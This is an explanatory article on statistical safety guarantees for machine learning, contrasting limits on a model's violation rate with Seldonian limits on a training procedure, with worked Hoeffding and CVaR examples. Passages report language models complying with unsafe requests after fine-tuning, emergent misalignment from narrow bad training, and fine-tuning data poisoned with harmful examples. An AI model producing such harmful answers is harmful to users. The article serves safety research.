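# Limiting the probability that training returns an unsafe AI model

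## Limits on a model and limits on the training that produces it

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from data, and in use it will meet situations that nobody tested. Its developers can therefore seldom promise that it will never do harm, so they state safety requirements as probabilities. A requirement can limit the model itself, for example by allowing it to misbehave in at most 1% of the situations it meets. It can also limit the training that produces the model, for example by allowing at most a 5% chance that a training run returns a model that breaks the 1% rule. Operations researchers call both of these chance constraints, meaning requirements that a condition hold with at least a stated probability. People easily confuse the two because both are stated as small percentages, but the 5% is a proportion of training runs, not of situations.

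### Training as a function of random data

The training procedure is the whole process that turns data into a model, including the learning method, its settings and any tests along the way. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, write it as a function, a, that takes a data set D and returns a model, a(D). Most procedures also draw random numbers, for instance to set a network's starting weights or to shuffle the training examples. In a tutorial on the same framework, researchers at UMass Amherst count these numbers as part of D, along with the examples.

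The training procedure returns the same model every time it is given the same D, which includes the random numbers used in training. If the developers had collected their examples a week later, or started from another random seed, they would have had a different D and so a different model. The model a(D) is therefore random, and so is whether it is safe.

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives an example of a reasonable learning method producing a bad rule from an unlucky sample. A newcomer to an island tastes some papayas to learn how to predict from colour and softness which ones are tasty. Even if 70% of the island's papayas are tasty, every papaya in the sample could be bad (with five papayas, the chance is about 1 in 400). In that case the newcomer may conclude that no papaya is tasty, which is wrong for 70% of the fruit.

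Training can go wrong even without bad luck. Thomas and colleagues generated 10,000 training sets of 1,000 imaginary job applicants each and fitted a straight line to every set, predicting an applicant's aptitude from the quality of the résumé. The lines varied, but on average they favoured one group of applicants over another by 0.67 points, on a scale where aptitudes mostly ran from −3 to 3. An infinite amount of data would give a line with the same bias, because the objective rewarded only accuracy. A limit on training therefore has to rule out both procedures that occasionally fail because of an unlucky sample and procedures that fail nearly every time.

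Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models vary from run to run in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They gave two small models further training on harmless instructions, five times per setting with only the random seed changed, and tested each resulting model on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. Some of that gap is measurement noise, because the models' answers were random and even an unchanged model scored differently from one test to the next.

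*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. In three of the twelve open models it covers, the effect was statistically significant under only one of two seeds. In all three, the effect was in the same direction under both seeds, but 1.7 to 2.9 times as large under the second.

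*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports the widest spread between training runs. Repeated runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outcomes, produced models with similar ability at the task but large differences in whether they admitted failure. Smaller experiments with the Gemma and Phi model families did not show the same spread. For the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten random seeds at each of five model sizes and found largely stable results, with some exceptions. Plausibly, runs differ little in what the training objective rewards directly but can differ more in behaviour it does not constrain, such as honest reporting of failure. If so, a developer who retrains a model and sees the same accuracy has learned little about whether it is as safe as before.

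### The two limits in symbols

Take one finished model and call it θ. Let W stand for a situation that the model may meet, drawn at random from a stated distribution. Thomas and colleagues use the example of a neural network that will control a robot tomorrow, where W is the state of the world that the robot will find. The limit on the model is then

Pr over W ( θ misbehaves in W ) ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the model's violation rate, the share of situations in which it misbehaves. The tolerance, ε, is the largest violation rate allowed. Training data appear nowhere in the formula. Once θ is fixed, so is the violation rate. The developer may not know this rate, but it is either within the tolerance or above it.

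The limit on the procedure needs a behavioural measure, g, which attaches a number to every model. A value above zero means that the model breaks whatever rule the user has laid down. The requirement is

Pr over D ( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here the data is random, and δ, the failure probability, is the largest permitted chance that the procedure returns a model that breaks the rule. A developer satisfies this limit by designing a suitable procedure a before any particular data set arrives. Thomas and colleagues stress the difference between the two formulas but write δ for the threshold in both, so readers have to check in each paper what is random.

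The measure g can take many forms. For the job applicants it was the gap between the two groups' average prediction errors, minus the largest gap that the user would accept. If g is instead the violation rate minus ε, the first limit fits inside the second:

Pr over D ( Pr over W ( a(D) misbehaves in W ) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, this means that, with probability at least 95% over the training data, the returned model misbehaves in at most 1% of situations. The inner probability is over the situations a given model will face, and the outer one is over the data sets that training might have used.

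Learning theorists have long used a guarantee of the same form, called "probably approximately correct", in which "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David explain why a learner needs both. A random sample may be unrepresentative, and δ allows for that possibility. Even a representative sample is finite and will miss some fine detail of the world, and ε allows for the resulting errors.

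### A thousand imagined training runs

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference. Let ε be 1% and δ be 5%. Suppose an observer runs two procedures 1,000 times each, with fresh data for every run, and knows the true violation rate of every resulting model.

| | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| Models returned in 1,000 runs | 960 that misbehave in 0.5% of situations, 40 that misbehave in 30% | 1,000 that misbehave in 1.2% |
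| Models above the 1% tolerance | 40 (4%) | 1,000 (100%) |
| Limit on the procedure, δ = 5% | met | broken |
| Violation rate averaged over all runs | 1.68% | 1.2% |

Procedure A meets the limit, because 40 failures in 1,000 runs is fewer than the 50 that δ allows. Procedure B breaks the limit because every run fails, although its models exceed the tolerance only slightly and do less harm on average than A's.

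Lowering ε to 0.4% makes A's model unacceptable in all 1,000 runs. If ε stays at 1% and δ is lowered to 3% instead, 960 of A's models are still acceptable and 40 are not, but A again breaks the limit because only 30 failures are now allowed. Raising ε to 1.5% brings B fully within the limit, whereas with ε at 1%, no value of δ below 100% would.

The guarantee limits how many models are bad, but not how bad they are. Procedure A in the table would still pass if its 40 failures misbehaved in every situation. In the worst case, 5% of runs return a model that always misbehaves and the other 95% return models exactly at the tolerance, for an average violation rate of 5.95%. Anyone who takes "95% confidence, 1% tolerance" to mean harm in about 1% of cases overall could therefore underestimate the rate by a factor of about six.

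### Independent samples and the upper confidence bound

A real developer, unlike an all-knowing observer, has only one or a few models and a finite number of test situations, and must infer the true violation rate from the violations found in testing.

The usual reasoning assumes that the test situations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every test situation comes from the same distribution, which for a safety test should be the one in which the tolerance is stated. Questions from last year's users may not qualify if next year's users ask about other things. "Independent" means that no draw influences another. If someone builds a test of 1,000 prompts by writing 100 prompts in ten wordings each, a model that mishandles one wording will probably mishandle the other nine, so the test provides an amount of information closer to that of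 100 independent draws than 1,000.

The model must also be independent of the test sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a predictor that memorises the correct answer for every example in its training set and answers "no" to everything else. It makes no errors on the training set, but its true error is 50%, because the correct answer in their example is "yes" half of the time. Developers therefore set some data aside before training and test only on that data.

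Given such a sample, a developer can compute an upper confidence bound, a number that exceeds the true value with at least a stated probability. A standard way to get one is an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It concerns independent random variables that stay within fixed ranges, and it limits the chance that their sum strays far from its expected value. For a sum S of n variables that each have a range of width b, the version in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* becomes

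Pr ( S − E[S] ≥ s ) ≤ exp( −2s² / (n b²) )

where E[S] is the expected value of S. A safety test has to worry about the opposite error, a sample that looks better than the truth. Applying the inequality to the negatives of the variables covers that case. After dividing by n to pass from sums to averages, the chance that the true mean exceeds the sample mean by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²/b²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound:

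upper confidence bound = sample mean + b × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For violations, each test situation gets a score of 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 if it does not. The sample mean is then the observed violation rate, and b is 1.

Suppose a procedure returns a model only if this bound is at most ε. The procedure can then return a model with a true violation rate above ε only when the bound is below the true rate, which happens with probability at most δ. The δ in Hoeffding's formula therefore becomes the δ in the limit on the procedure. This probability is over the data, as the limit requires, because the held-out sample is part of D.

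The formula requires a lot of data. With δ = 5%, a model that passes 1,000 tests without a violation has a bound of 0 + √(3.0/2,000), or about 3.9%, far above a tolerance of 1%. Getting the bound down to 1% would take about 15,000 situations with no violations, or about 60,000 if the model misbehaved in 0.5% of them. Lowering ε takes far more data than lowering δ, because δ enters only through a logarithm. With no violations, cutting δ from 5% to 0.5% raises the requirement from 15,000 situations to about 26,500, while cutting ε from 1% to 0.1% raises it to about 1.5 million.

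Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution within the stated range, and Thomas and colleagues note that such bounds tend to be overly conservative as a result. UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* instead uses Student's t-statistic, which replaces the fixed range b with the spread observed in the sample and usually gives a tighter bound. This method assumes that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed, which can be badly wrong when violations are rare. If the sample contains no violations, its observed spread is zero and so is the bound, so ten tests without a violation would seem to prove that the model never misbehaves.

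Researchers disagree about where to place the limit and how to justify it. Some constrain the violation rate of the model itself. Others follow the Seldonian framework and constrain the training procedure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) extends that approach to language models, with a sample of prompts as D. Some guarantees use scenarios, which are sampled situations imposed as constraints on the optimisation, while others must hold over an ambiguity set, which is a collection of possible distributions. Other researchers prefer to control average harm while a model is in use. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares its guarantee with the Seldonian one and concludes that neither strictly dominates. The disputes are about what a developer can infer from δ about the one model in hand, how rare a harm the data can rule out, and whether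 the safety test measures the harm that matters.

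## Limiting how often the model itself may misbehave

The main argument for placing the limit on the model is that its violation rate describes what users will experience. Only the model that developers release affects people, and if it misbehaves often, it doesn't help them that most other training runs would have produced a safer one. A limit on the training procedure needs a rule of this kind anyway, because someone has to decide which models count as bad.

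A developer could instead require that the model never misbehave. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) describes a chance constraint as a compromise with that requirement, which can be too restrictive or even impossible to meet. A developer could also limit only the average harm. That is much easier to compute, but the average can be low even when a sizeable minority of cases go badly wrong.

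### Chance-constrained programming

The method grew out of work in the 1950s for Standard Oil of New Jersey, where Charnes, Cooper and Symonds were planning the production, storage and distribution of heating oil. A company that stocked enough oil for every conceivable winter would pay for a great deal of storage that it almost never used. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, presented a general method for planning under such uncertainty. In its basic modern form, the problem is

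minimise f(θ) subject to Pr over W ( g(θ, W) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − ε

θ is whatever the planner can choose, such as a production schedule or the weights of a neural network, and f is what the planner wants to keep low, such as cost or prediction error. The function g now scores one model in one situation, and a score above zero means the model misbehaves there. The constraint is the limit on the model from the previous section. The solution is the model with the lowest f among those whose violation rate is within the tolerance.

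### The normal case

Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, studied conditions under which such a problem turns into one with no random elements. The simplest example is a score g(θ, W) that follows a normal distribution, with a mean μ(θ) and a standard deviation σ(θ) that depend on the model. A normal variable stays below its mean plus 1.645 standard deviations 95% of the time. With ε at 5%, the chance constraint is therefore the same as

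μ(θ) + 1.645 σ(θ) ≤ 0

The average score must be below zero by a margin that grows with the standard deviation of the scores. A model with an average of −1 passes if its standard deviation is at most 0.61 and fails otherwise.

Stanford's lecture slides *Chance constrained optimization* apply this formula to an investor choosing among ten assets with normally distributed returns. The portfolio with the highest expected return earns 10.66% on average but has a 20.3% chance of losing money. Limiting that chance to 5% lowers the expected return to 7.51%. Dividing the money equally among the ten assets gives the steadiest returns of the three portfolios, but the average return is only 3.41%, so the chance of loss is still 18.9%.

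### Why most chance constraints are hard to solve

Outside a few such cases, even checking the constraint can take a lot of computation. Often the only way to estimate a violation rate is to simulate many situations and count the violations. If the rate is one in a million, the first violation will take about a million simulations to appear, and an optimiser has to repeat the simulations for every model it considers. Nemirovski and Shapiro give the example of a linear constraint whose coefficients vary uniformly and independently within fixed ranges. No efficient algorithm can compute its violation probability to high accuracy unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

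The set of acceptable models can also be non-convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it, and optimisers rely on this property to find the best solution efficiently. Suppose a model has a single setting between 0 and 10. In 4% of situations it misbehaves unless the setting is 3 or lower, in another 4% it misbehaves unless the setting is 7 or higher, and in the rest any setting will do. With a tolerance of 5%, settings of 2 and 8 are both acceptable because each fails in 4% of situations, but their midpoint, 5, is unacceptable because it fails in 8%. An optimiser that starts near 2 and improves the setting in small steps may never reach 8, even if 8 is better.

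Both difficulties remain even when the planner knows the distribution of W exactly, which in practice is seldom true.

### Stricter constraints that are easier to solve

Nemirovski and Shapiro replace the chance constraint with a stricter, convex one. Any solution to the new problem also satisfies the original constraint, but it may not be the best solution that does.

The violation rate is the average of a yes/no count, which is 1 when the score is above zero and 0 otherwise. This count jumps at zero, and the jump causes much of the trouble. Nemirovski and Shapiro put a convex curve in its place that never falls below it. The average of the curve is then at least as large as the violation rate, so keeping that average at or below ε also keeps the violation rate there. The tightest curve of this kind is a ramp, which gives the constraint

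E[ max( 1 + g(θ, W)/t, 0 ) ] ≤ ε

where E is the average over situations and t is any positive number. The ramp is zero for scores below −t, reaches 1 at a score of zero and keeps rising from there. Scores that are safe by only a small margin therefore count as partial violations, and bad violations count as more than one.

The optimiser can choose t along with θ. With the best choice of t, the ramp constraint requires the conditional value at risk (CVaR) to be at or below zero. For a continuous distribution, CVaR is the average score in the worst ε share of situations.

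Suppose a developer tests a model in 100 situations with ε at 5%, and the five worst scores are 3, 1, 0, −2 and −4. Their average is −0.4, so the model passes. If the worst score were 10 instead of 3, the average would be 1 and the model would fail. In both cases the model misbehaves in two of the 100 situations, so the original chance constraint would accept it.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, made the measure practical by proving that

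CVaR = minimum over c of ( c + E[ max( g(θ, W) − c, 0 ) ] / ε )

An optimiser can search for c and θ together, without first identifying the worst situations. If g is convex in θ, so is the whole expression. For portfolios, where losses are linear in the amounts invested, sampling situations turns the problem into a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of sampled situations.

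One of their examples shows how large a loss a chance constraint can ignore. A hedge for a portfolio of Japanese shares and options had a 95% chance of gaining 205,927 or more. In the other 5% of cases, it lost 1,183,040 on average, nearly six times as much. The hedge would have passed a rule that allowed a 5% chance of loss, but it would have failed the CVaR version of that rule.

For normally distributed scores, the stricter CVaR constraint replaces the multiplier 1.645 with about 2.06, so a model that only just satisfies it has a violation rate of about 2%. A developer who was willing to accept 5% therefore gives up some performance for safety that the original limit did not require.

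A neural network's behaviour is not a convex function of its weights, so even with the approximation, no method is guaranteed to find the best acceptable model. But the approximation is at least as large as the yes/no count with or without convexity, so a network that satisfies the stricter constraint still satisfies the original one.

### What a limit on the average misses

The Stanford slides also compare CVaR with imposing each constraint only on average. In a problem with ten random constraints, the aim was for all ten to hold at once at least 90% of the time. The solution that satisfied them on average earned a revenue of 7.98, but all ten held in only 3% of fresh simulations. The CVaR solution earned 3.60, and all ten held in 96%.

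Limits on averages are common in language model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a scoring model fitted to people's preferences supplies the rewards. Safe RLHF, a variant, uses two scoring models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and keeps the average cost below a limit. Safe responses can therefore offset unsafe ones, a weakness that Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. For example, if a cost above zero means a response is unsafe and the limit on the average is also zero, two responses with costs of −10 and 5 pass because their average is −2.5, although the second is unsafe.

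Peng and colleagues also produced the problem in training. They started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. Training that penalised every unsafe response, and gave no credit for very safe ones, reduced the number of unsafe responses. Their formal target was a model with no unsafe responses, which they concede may be impossible to find, whereas a chance constraint allows unsafe responses up to a set probability.

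Other researchers have trained language models to improve their worst responses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) modifies RLHF to maximise the average reward among the worst responses to each prompt. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues compared the full distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model and gave extra weight to the highest costs. With CVaR weights, 97% of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses were safe, compared with 93% when training limited the average cost. The CVaR-trained model had the higher average cost, so a developer who compared only averages would have chosen the model with fewer safe responses.

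The cost model that guided the training also scored that comparison, which probably makes the result look better than it is. When GPT-4o-mini compared the two models' answers to a separate set of harmful prompts, it rated the CVaR-trained model less harmful in 28.6% of cases and more harmful in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. That gap is smaller than the variation between training runs. The mathematical case against average limits is strong, but these experiments provide only modest evidence that tail-weighted training makes language models safer on new kinds of prompt.

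### Fine-tuning a language model under a chance constraint

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply a chance constraint directly to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished language model to a task. Fine-tuning can erode a model's safety, especially if someone has slipped harmful examples into the data. Their method uses a second data set of prompts paired with safe answers. For each pair, they measure how much less likely the safe answer has become since fine-tuning began:

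Δ = log( probability under the reference model ) − log( probability under the fine-tuned model )

The reference model is the model before fine-tuning. A positive Δ means that the safe answer has become less likely. The constraint allows Δ to exceed a threshold τ on at most a share ε of the pairs. In the main experiments, τ is 0.1 and ε is 5%, so at most one safe answer in twenty may lose more than about a tenth of its original probability.

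They first prove that a limit on the mean loss cannot replace a limit on the share of pairs over the threshold. Suppose the mean loss may be at most 0.05 and the threshold τ is 0.1. If 40% of the pairs have a loss of 0.12 and the rest have none, the mean is 0.048, which is within the limit, yet 40% are over the threshold. The same construction works for any share that, multiplied by τ, is less than the limit on the mean.

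The proof does not rule out using a very strict limit on the mean loss to limit the share of pairs with a loss above 0.1. If no pair has a negative loss, that share cannot exceed the mean divided by 0.1, so a mean of at most 0.005 would guarantee a share of at most 5%. This guarantee fails if losses can be negative, because pairs on which the model has improved can then offset pairs on which it has become worse.

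Next, Entesari and Fazlyab replace the yes/no count with a smooth or piecewise linear upper bound, since training needs a slope to follow and the count is flat everywhere except at its jump. Their experiments use Nemirovski and Shapiro's ramp, with t fixed at 0.1. The quantity that must stay at or below zero is

s(θ) = average over the pairs of max( 1 + (Δ − τ)/t, 0 ) − ε

Because τ and t are both 0.1, the ramp simplifies to 10 × max(Δ, 0). Limiting its average to 5% therefore limits the average of max(Δ, 0) to 0.005. In these experiments, the chance constraint is in effect a very strict limit on an average, in which improvements on some pairs do not offset worsening on others. It also gives equal weight to every pair that has become worse, however slightly.

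The last part of the method corrects the training steps. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction −∇L, which reduces the task loss L fastest. The method accepts a direction d only if

∇s · d ≤ −κ s(θ)

The left-hand side is the rate at which the step would increase s, and κ is a positive constant. If s is well below zero, the model has room to spare and s may rise. Close to the limit it may hardly rise at all, and above the limit it has to fall. If the ordinary direction satisfies this condition, the method leaves it alone. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that will satisfy the condition:

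d = −∇L − λ∇s, where λ = ( κ s − ∇s · ∇L ) / ‖∇s‖²

Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to one divided by the learning rate, which is the size of each training step. To a first approximation, a step can then use up all the remaining room but no more, and a step that starts above the limit is meant to return to it at once. This works precisely only if s and its slope are known exactly, but the experiments estimate both from ten safety pairs at each step, so the model can drift over the limit. Estimating them also roughly doubles the training time per step.

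### The experiments with poisoned data

Entesari and Fazlyab tested three open models, Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained each on 5,000 prompts with safe answers from BeaverTails, a public collection of answers labelled safe or unsafe. The resulting "aligned" models served as references. They then fine-tuned each aligned model on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful prompts with harmful answers and half from one of three ordinary tasks: judging whether a sentence is positive or negative (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) or solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

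To measure harm, they gave each model 700 harmful prompts kept out of training. An automatic classifier scored the answers, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored above 0.4. The results for fine-tuned models are averages over three random seeds.

| | Original model | Aligned model | Fine-tuned, no defence | Fine-tuned, chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after SST-2: Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
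| Harmful answers after SST-2: Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Harmful answers after SST-2: Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |
| GSM8K problems solved: Qwen-3.5-4B | 28.0% | 17.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| GSM8K problems solved: Qwen-3.5-9B | 38.0% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| GSM8K problems solved: Llama-3.1-8B | 18.5% | 17.5% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

The constraint kept harm close to the aligned model's level in all three cases. Under the constraint, the share of harmful data also made little difference. On Qwen-3.5-4B with SST-2, raising that share from 5% to 50% increased the rate of harmful answers from 31.1% to 34.0% with the constraint, and from 42.5% to 54.6% without it.

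The chance constraint lowered the small Qwen model's accuracy on SST-2 only slightly, from 97.3% to 95.7%. On GSM8K, the same model's accuracy fell from 63.3% without a defence to 26.7%, slightly below the original model's score, while harmful answers fell from 63.7% to 36.0%. With two other defences, SafeLoRA and AsFT, harm was about as low but the model solved only about 14% of the problems, so the chance constraint offered the best trade-off among the cautious methods. With SafeGrad, a less cautious method, the model solved 54.2% of the problems, and harmful answers were at 49.5%.

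On SST-2 the method's advantage over other defences is less clear. SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weights after fine-tuning and needs no safety data, left the small Qwen model with 36.3% harmful answers, which differs from the method's result by no more than the variation between seeds. None of the seven other defences in the main comparison is a plain average limit of similar strictness, so the experiments support the method as a whole but do not show how much of its success comes from the chance constraint.

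### How a 5% tolerance allows 34% harmful answers

The 5% tolerance applies to fixed pairs of prompts and safe answers, and limits the share of pairs whose safe answer has become noticeably less likely. It doesn't limit the share of harmful answers among those the model writes itself, which was 34% on other prompts.

If the aligned model usually gives instructions when someone asks how to break into a house, the fine-tuned model can do so just as often without violating the constraint, because refusal has not become less likely. The aligned version of Qwen-3.5-4B answered 35% of the test prompts harmfully, so a method that preserved its behaviour perfectly would also score 35%. The larger Qwen model and the Llama model were more harmful after safety training than before it, so the constraint preserved reference models that were worse than the originals.

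The tolerance ε also has little influence on the harm users would see. When Entesari and Fazlyab varied ε from 1% to 20% on the small Qwen model, the share of harmful answers stayed between 30.0% and 32.0% with no clear trend, so a developer could not use ε to choose an acceptable rate of harm.

A further experiment suggests that the likelihood of fixed answers is a poor measure of safety. Entesari and Fazlyab started from a version of the small Qwen model that another method, Antibody, had made safer, with 20.4% of its answers harmful. Fine-tuning on SST-2 under the chance constraint kept the model close to this starting point on the likelihood measure, but harmful answers rose to 37.8%. They suggest that the measure does not fully capture the extra safety, and that the settings, which they had tuned for the other reference model, were probably too loose for this one. They propose applying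 the constraint to a learned score of the model's own answers instead. This would measure harm more directly, but the result would depend on the score's accuracy.

### No guarantee for new prompts

Entesari and Fazlyab prove no guarantee about prompts outside the safety data. Their constraint applies only to the 5,000 pairs used in training. They also do not report what share of those pairs exceeded the threshold when training ended, so it is unclear whether the constraint held even on those pairs. Their test on 700 held-out prompts provides useful evidence about new situations, but it measures harmful answers rather than the quantity that the constraint limits.

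A guarantee would need an upper confidence bound computed from safety pairs held out of training. With 5,000 such pairs and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality puts that bound about 1.7 percentage points above the observed share of pairs over the threshold. To support a tolerance of 5%, the observed share would have to be no higher than about 3.3%. The 95% is a probability over the data, so a developer who wants to prove from data that a model respects its limit also needs to limit the probability that the procedure for producing and testing the model returns an unsafe one.

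## Limiting the probability that training returns an unsafe model

A developer who wants to prove from data that a model is safe usually cannot tell by inspection which models are safe. The Seldonian framework therefore requires that the probability of training returning an unsafe model be no more than a small, stated value. Thomas and colleagues set out the framework in a 2017 preprint, and *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) revised and extended it.

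The framework distinguishes the designer, who invents a learning method, from the user, who applies it. The user may be a doctor or a business analyst with little training in statistics. Someone who wants a robot never to hurt people can recognise an injury in a recording, but can't say which settings of a large neural network would lead to one. Most chance-constrained methods require the user to know the distribution of situations the model will encounter, and penalty methods require a well-chosen penalty. UMass' *AI Safety*, an introduction to the framework, argues that after a failure people should ask how designers could have let the user prevent it, instead of what the user did wrong.

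### Two requirements that do not work

Let S be the set of safe models. An obvious way to state the goal is

maximise f(θ) subject to Pr( θ ∈ S ) ≥ 1 − δ

where f measures performance. Thomas and colleagues reject this because nothing in the constraint is random. A particular model is either in S or not, so the probability is 1 or 0. The constraint then amounts to "choose a safe model", which is no help to someone who doesn't know S.

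Another option is to replace the probability with a degree of belief computed from the data. The procedure might count a model as safe if a 95% upper confidence bound on its behavioural measure, g, is at or below zero. Each unsafe model then has at most a 5% chance of passing. But training searches through many models and returns the best one that passes. Since any of the unsafe models could pass, the probability that training returns one can exceed 5%.

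Thomas and colleagues show that the probability of returning an unsafe model can reach min(1, δ × the number of models). With δ at 5%, that is 50% for ten models and 100% for twenty. This worst case occurs when no two unsafe models pass on the same data. If the errors are independent, ten unsafe models give a 40% chance that at least one passes, and a hundred give more than 99%. An unsafe model that passes may well be the one the search returns, because ignoring safety often improves performance. A neural network has an enormous number of possible settings, so for networks the bound is 100% and provides no guarantee.

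This objection applies to beliefs built from likelihoods or confidence bounds. A Bayesian with a correct prior (correct probabilities for every possible state of the world before seeing the data) could search any number of models and still trust the resulting probabilities. But the guarantee would then depend on the prior, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify a prior for the behaviour of a large network.

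### The Seldonian optimisation problem

Thomas and colleagues move the search from models to procedures:

maximise f(a) over procedures a

subject to Pr over D ( gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for each i from 1 to n

They call this a Seldonian optimisation problem, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Here f scores a whole procedure, for example by the average accuracy of the models it returns. The user supplies the measures gᵢ and the failure probabilities δᵢ. The designer has to satisfy the constraints without knowing which measures users will choose.

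The probability limit applies to each constraint separately, so with two constraints and 5% allowed for each, up to 10% of training runs could break at least one. A user who needs both to hold together can combine them into a single measure that is 0 when both hold and 1 otherwise.

Finding the best procedure is generally intractable, so a procedure counts as Seldonian if it satisfies the constraints and is designed to do well on f, even if it is not the best.

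The user doesn't need to know the value of g for any model, but must specify how to estimate it from data. In one version, the user provides a formula for unbiased estimates, which are right on average. In another, the user types an expression such as |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1, where FN is the false negative rate, the share of actual positives that the model misses.

Sometimes no procedure can deliver what the user asks for, because there is too little data or the demands conflict. Suppose one group of job applicants has an average aptitude two points above another's, and the user wants both the average predictions and the average prediction errors to be nearly equal across the groups. If the average predictions are equal, the average errors must differ by two points.

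In such cases the procedure may return No Solution Found instead of a model. Under the framework, this output satisfies every constraint. For example, *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) sets g to zero for it. (The 2017 preprint has the sign reversed, which would make every No Solution Found a violation.) A procedure that always returns No Solution Found is therefore Seldonian but useless, and f should give it a low score.

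### Splitting the data and testing one candidate

Thomas and colleagues first built a Seldonian version of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Its user wants to predict job applicants' aptitude accurately while keeping the difference in average prediction error between two groups to at most ε. The procedure has three steps.

It first splits the data at random, putting 20% into a candidate set and 80% into a safety set.

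Next, the procedure uses the candidate set to choose a single line, the candidate model. The most accurate line would often fail the safety test, so the procedure searches for the most accurate line that is predicted to pass. It predicts the result by computing the test's bound from the candidate data, but using the size of the safety set. It assigns each line predicted to fail a loss equal to a value above the largest possible squared error, plus the amount by which the predicted bound exceeds ε. Every line predicted to pass therefore ranks above every line predicted to fail.

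These predictions tend to be too optimistic because the search has already fitted the line to the candidate data. The version in UMass Amherst's tutorial doubles the margin of error at this stage, which the tutorial calls "a hack".

In the last step, the safety test, the procedure pairs each applicant from one group in the safety set with an applicant from the other group and subtracts the second applicant's prediction error from the first's. The average of these differences estimates the disparity between the groups. Because a disparity in either direction counts, the procedure computes an upper confidence bound for each direction and allows each bound a failure probability of δ/2. If both bounds are at or below ε, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found.

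The proof that this satisfies the limit extends the earlier argument about violation rates to any measure g. Let θc be the candidate and U the upper confidence bound on g(θc) from the safety set. The procedure can return an unsafe model only if the bound has failed:

Pr( g(a(D)) > 0 ) = Pr( g(θc) > 0 and U ≤ 0 ) ≤ Pr( U < g(θc) ) ≤ δ

The last inequality depends on the split. The candidate set alone determines θc, so the safety set is independent of θc, and the bound fails with probability at most δ whichever candidate the search chooses.

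If the search had also used the safety data, it could have picked a line because the line's errors happened to balance in that sample. It could even have picked one with a sample disparity of exactly zero. The test result would then have been zero plus a margin of error, no matter how large the disparity was among future applicants.

The proof assumes nothing about how the procedure found the candidate, except that the candidate's training did not use the safety data. A poor search leads to less accurate models or more refusals, but it does not raise the probability of returning an unsafe model above δ. The candidate could be a neural network that nobody understands or a fine-tuned language model.

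The split leaves less data for improving the model, because the safety set cannot be used for that. Thomas and colleagues do not settle how best to divide the data, or whether testing several candidates would work better than testing one. If a designer fixes a short list of candidates in advance, they can skip the split, test every candidate on all the data, and divide δ among the tests. The chance that any of the bounds fails is then still at most δ.

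### Penalty weights and stated limits

A more common way to discourage bad behaviour is to add a penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, to the training objective. Thomas and colleagues use their simulated job applicants to explain the drawbacks. Ordinary regression produced an average disparity of −0.67 for these applicants, where the minus sign means that the regression favoured group B over group A.

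The disparity in this simulation comes from making the predictions as accurate as possible, not from any of the usual causes. The groups are equally large, the data contain no bias against either, and a straight line is the right kind of model. Aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and the quality of a résumé equals aptitude plus random noise. Because of the noise, the most accurate line has a slope of 2/3, which pulls everyone's prediction towards the overall average of zero. This lowers the predictions for most of group A and raises them for most of group B.

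With these distributions, a line of slope s has a disparity of 2(s − 1). A slope of 2/3 gives a disparity of −0.67, and keeping the disparity within 0.1 of zero requires a slope of at least 0.95. Raising the slope from 2/3 to 0.95 increases the mean squared error from 0.67 to about 0.91, so no method can meet the limit without a substantial loss of accuracy.

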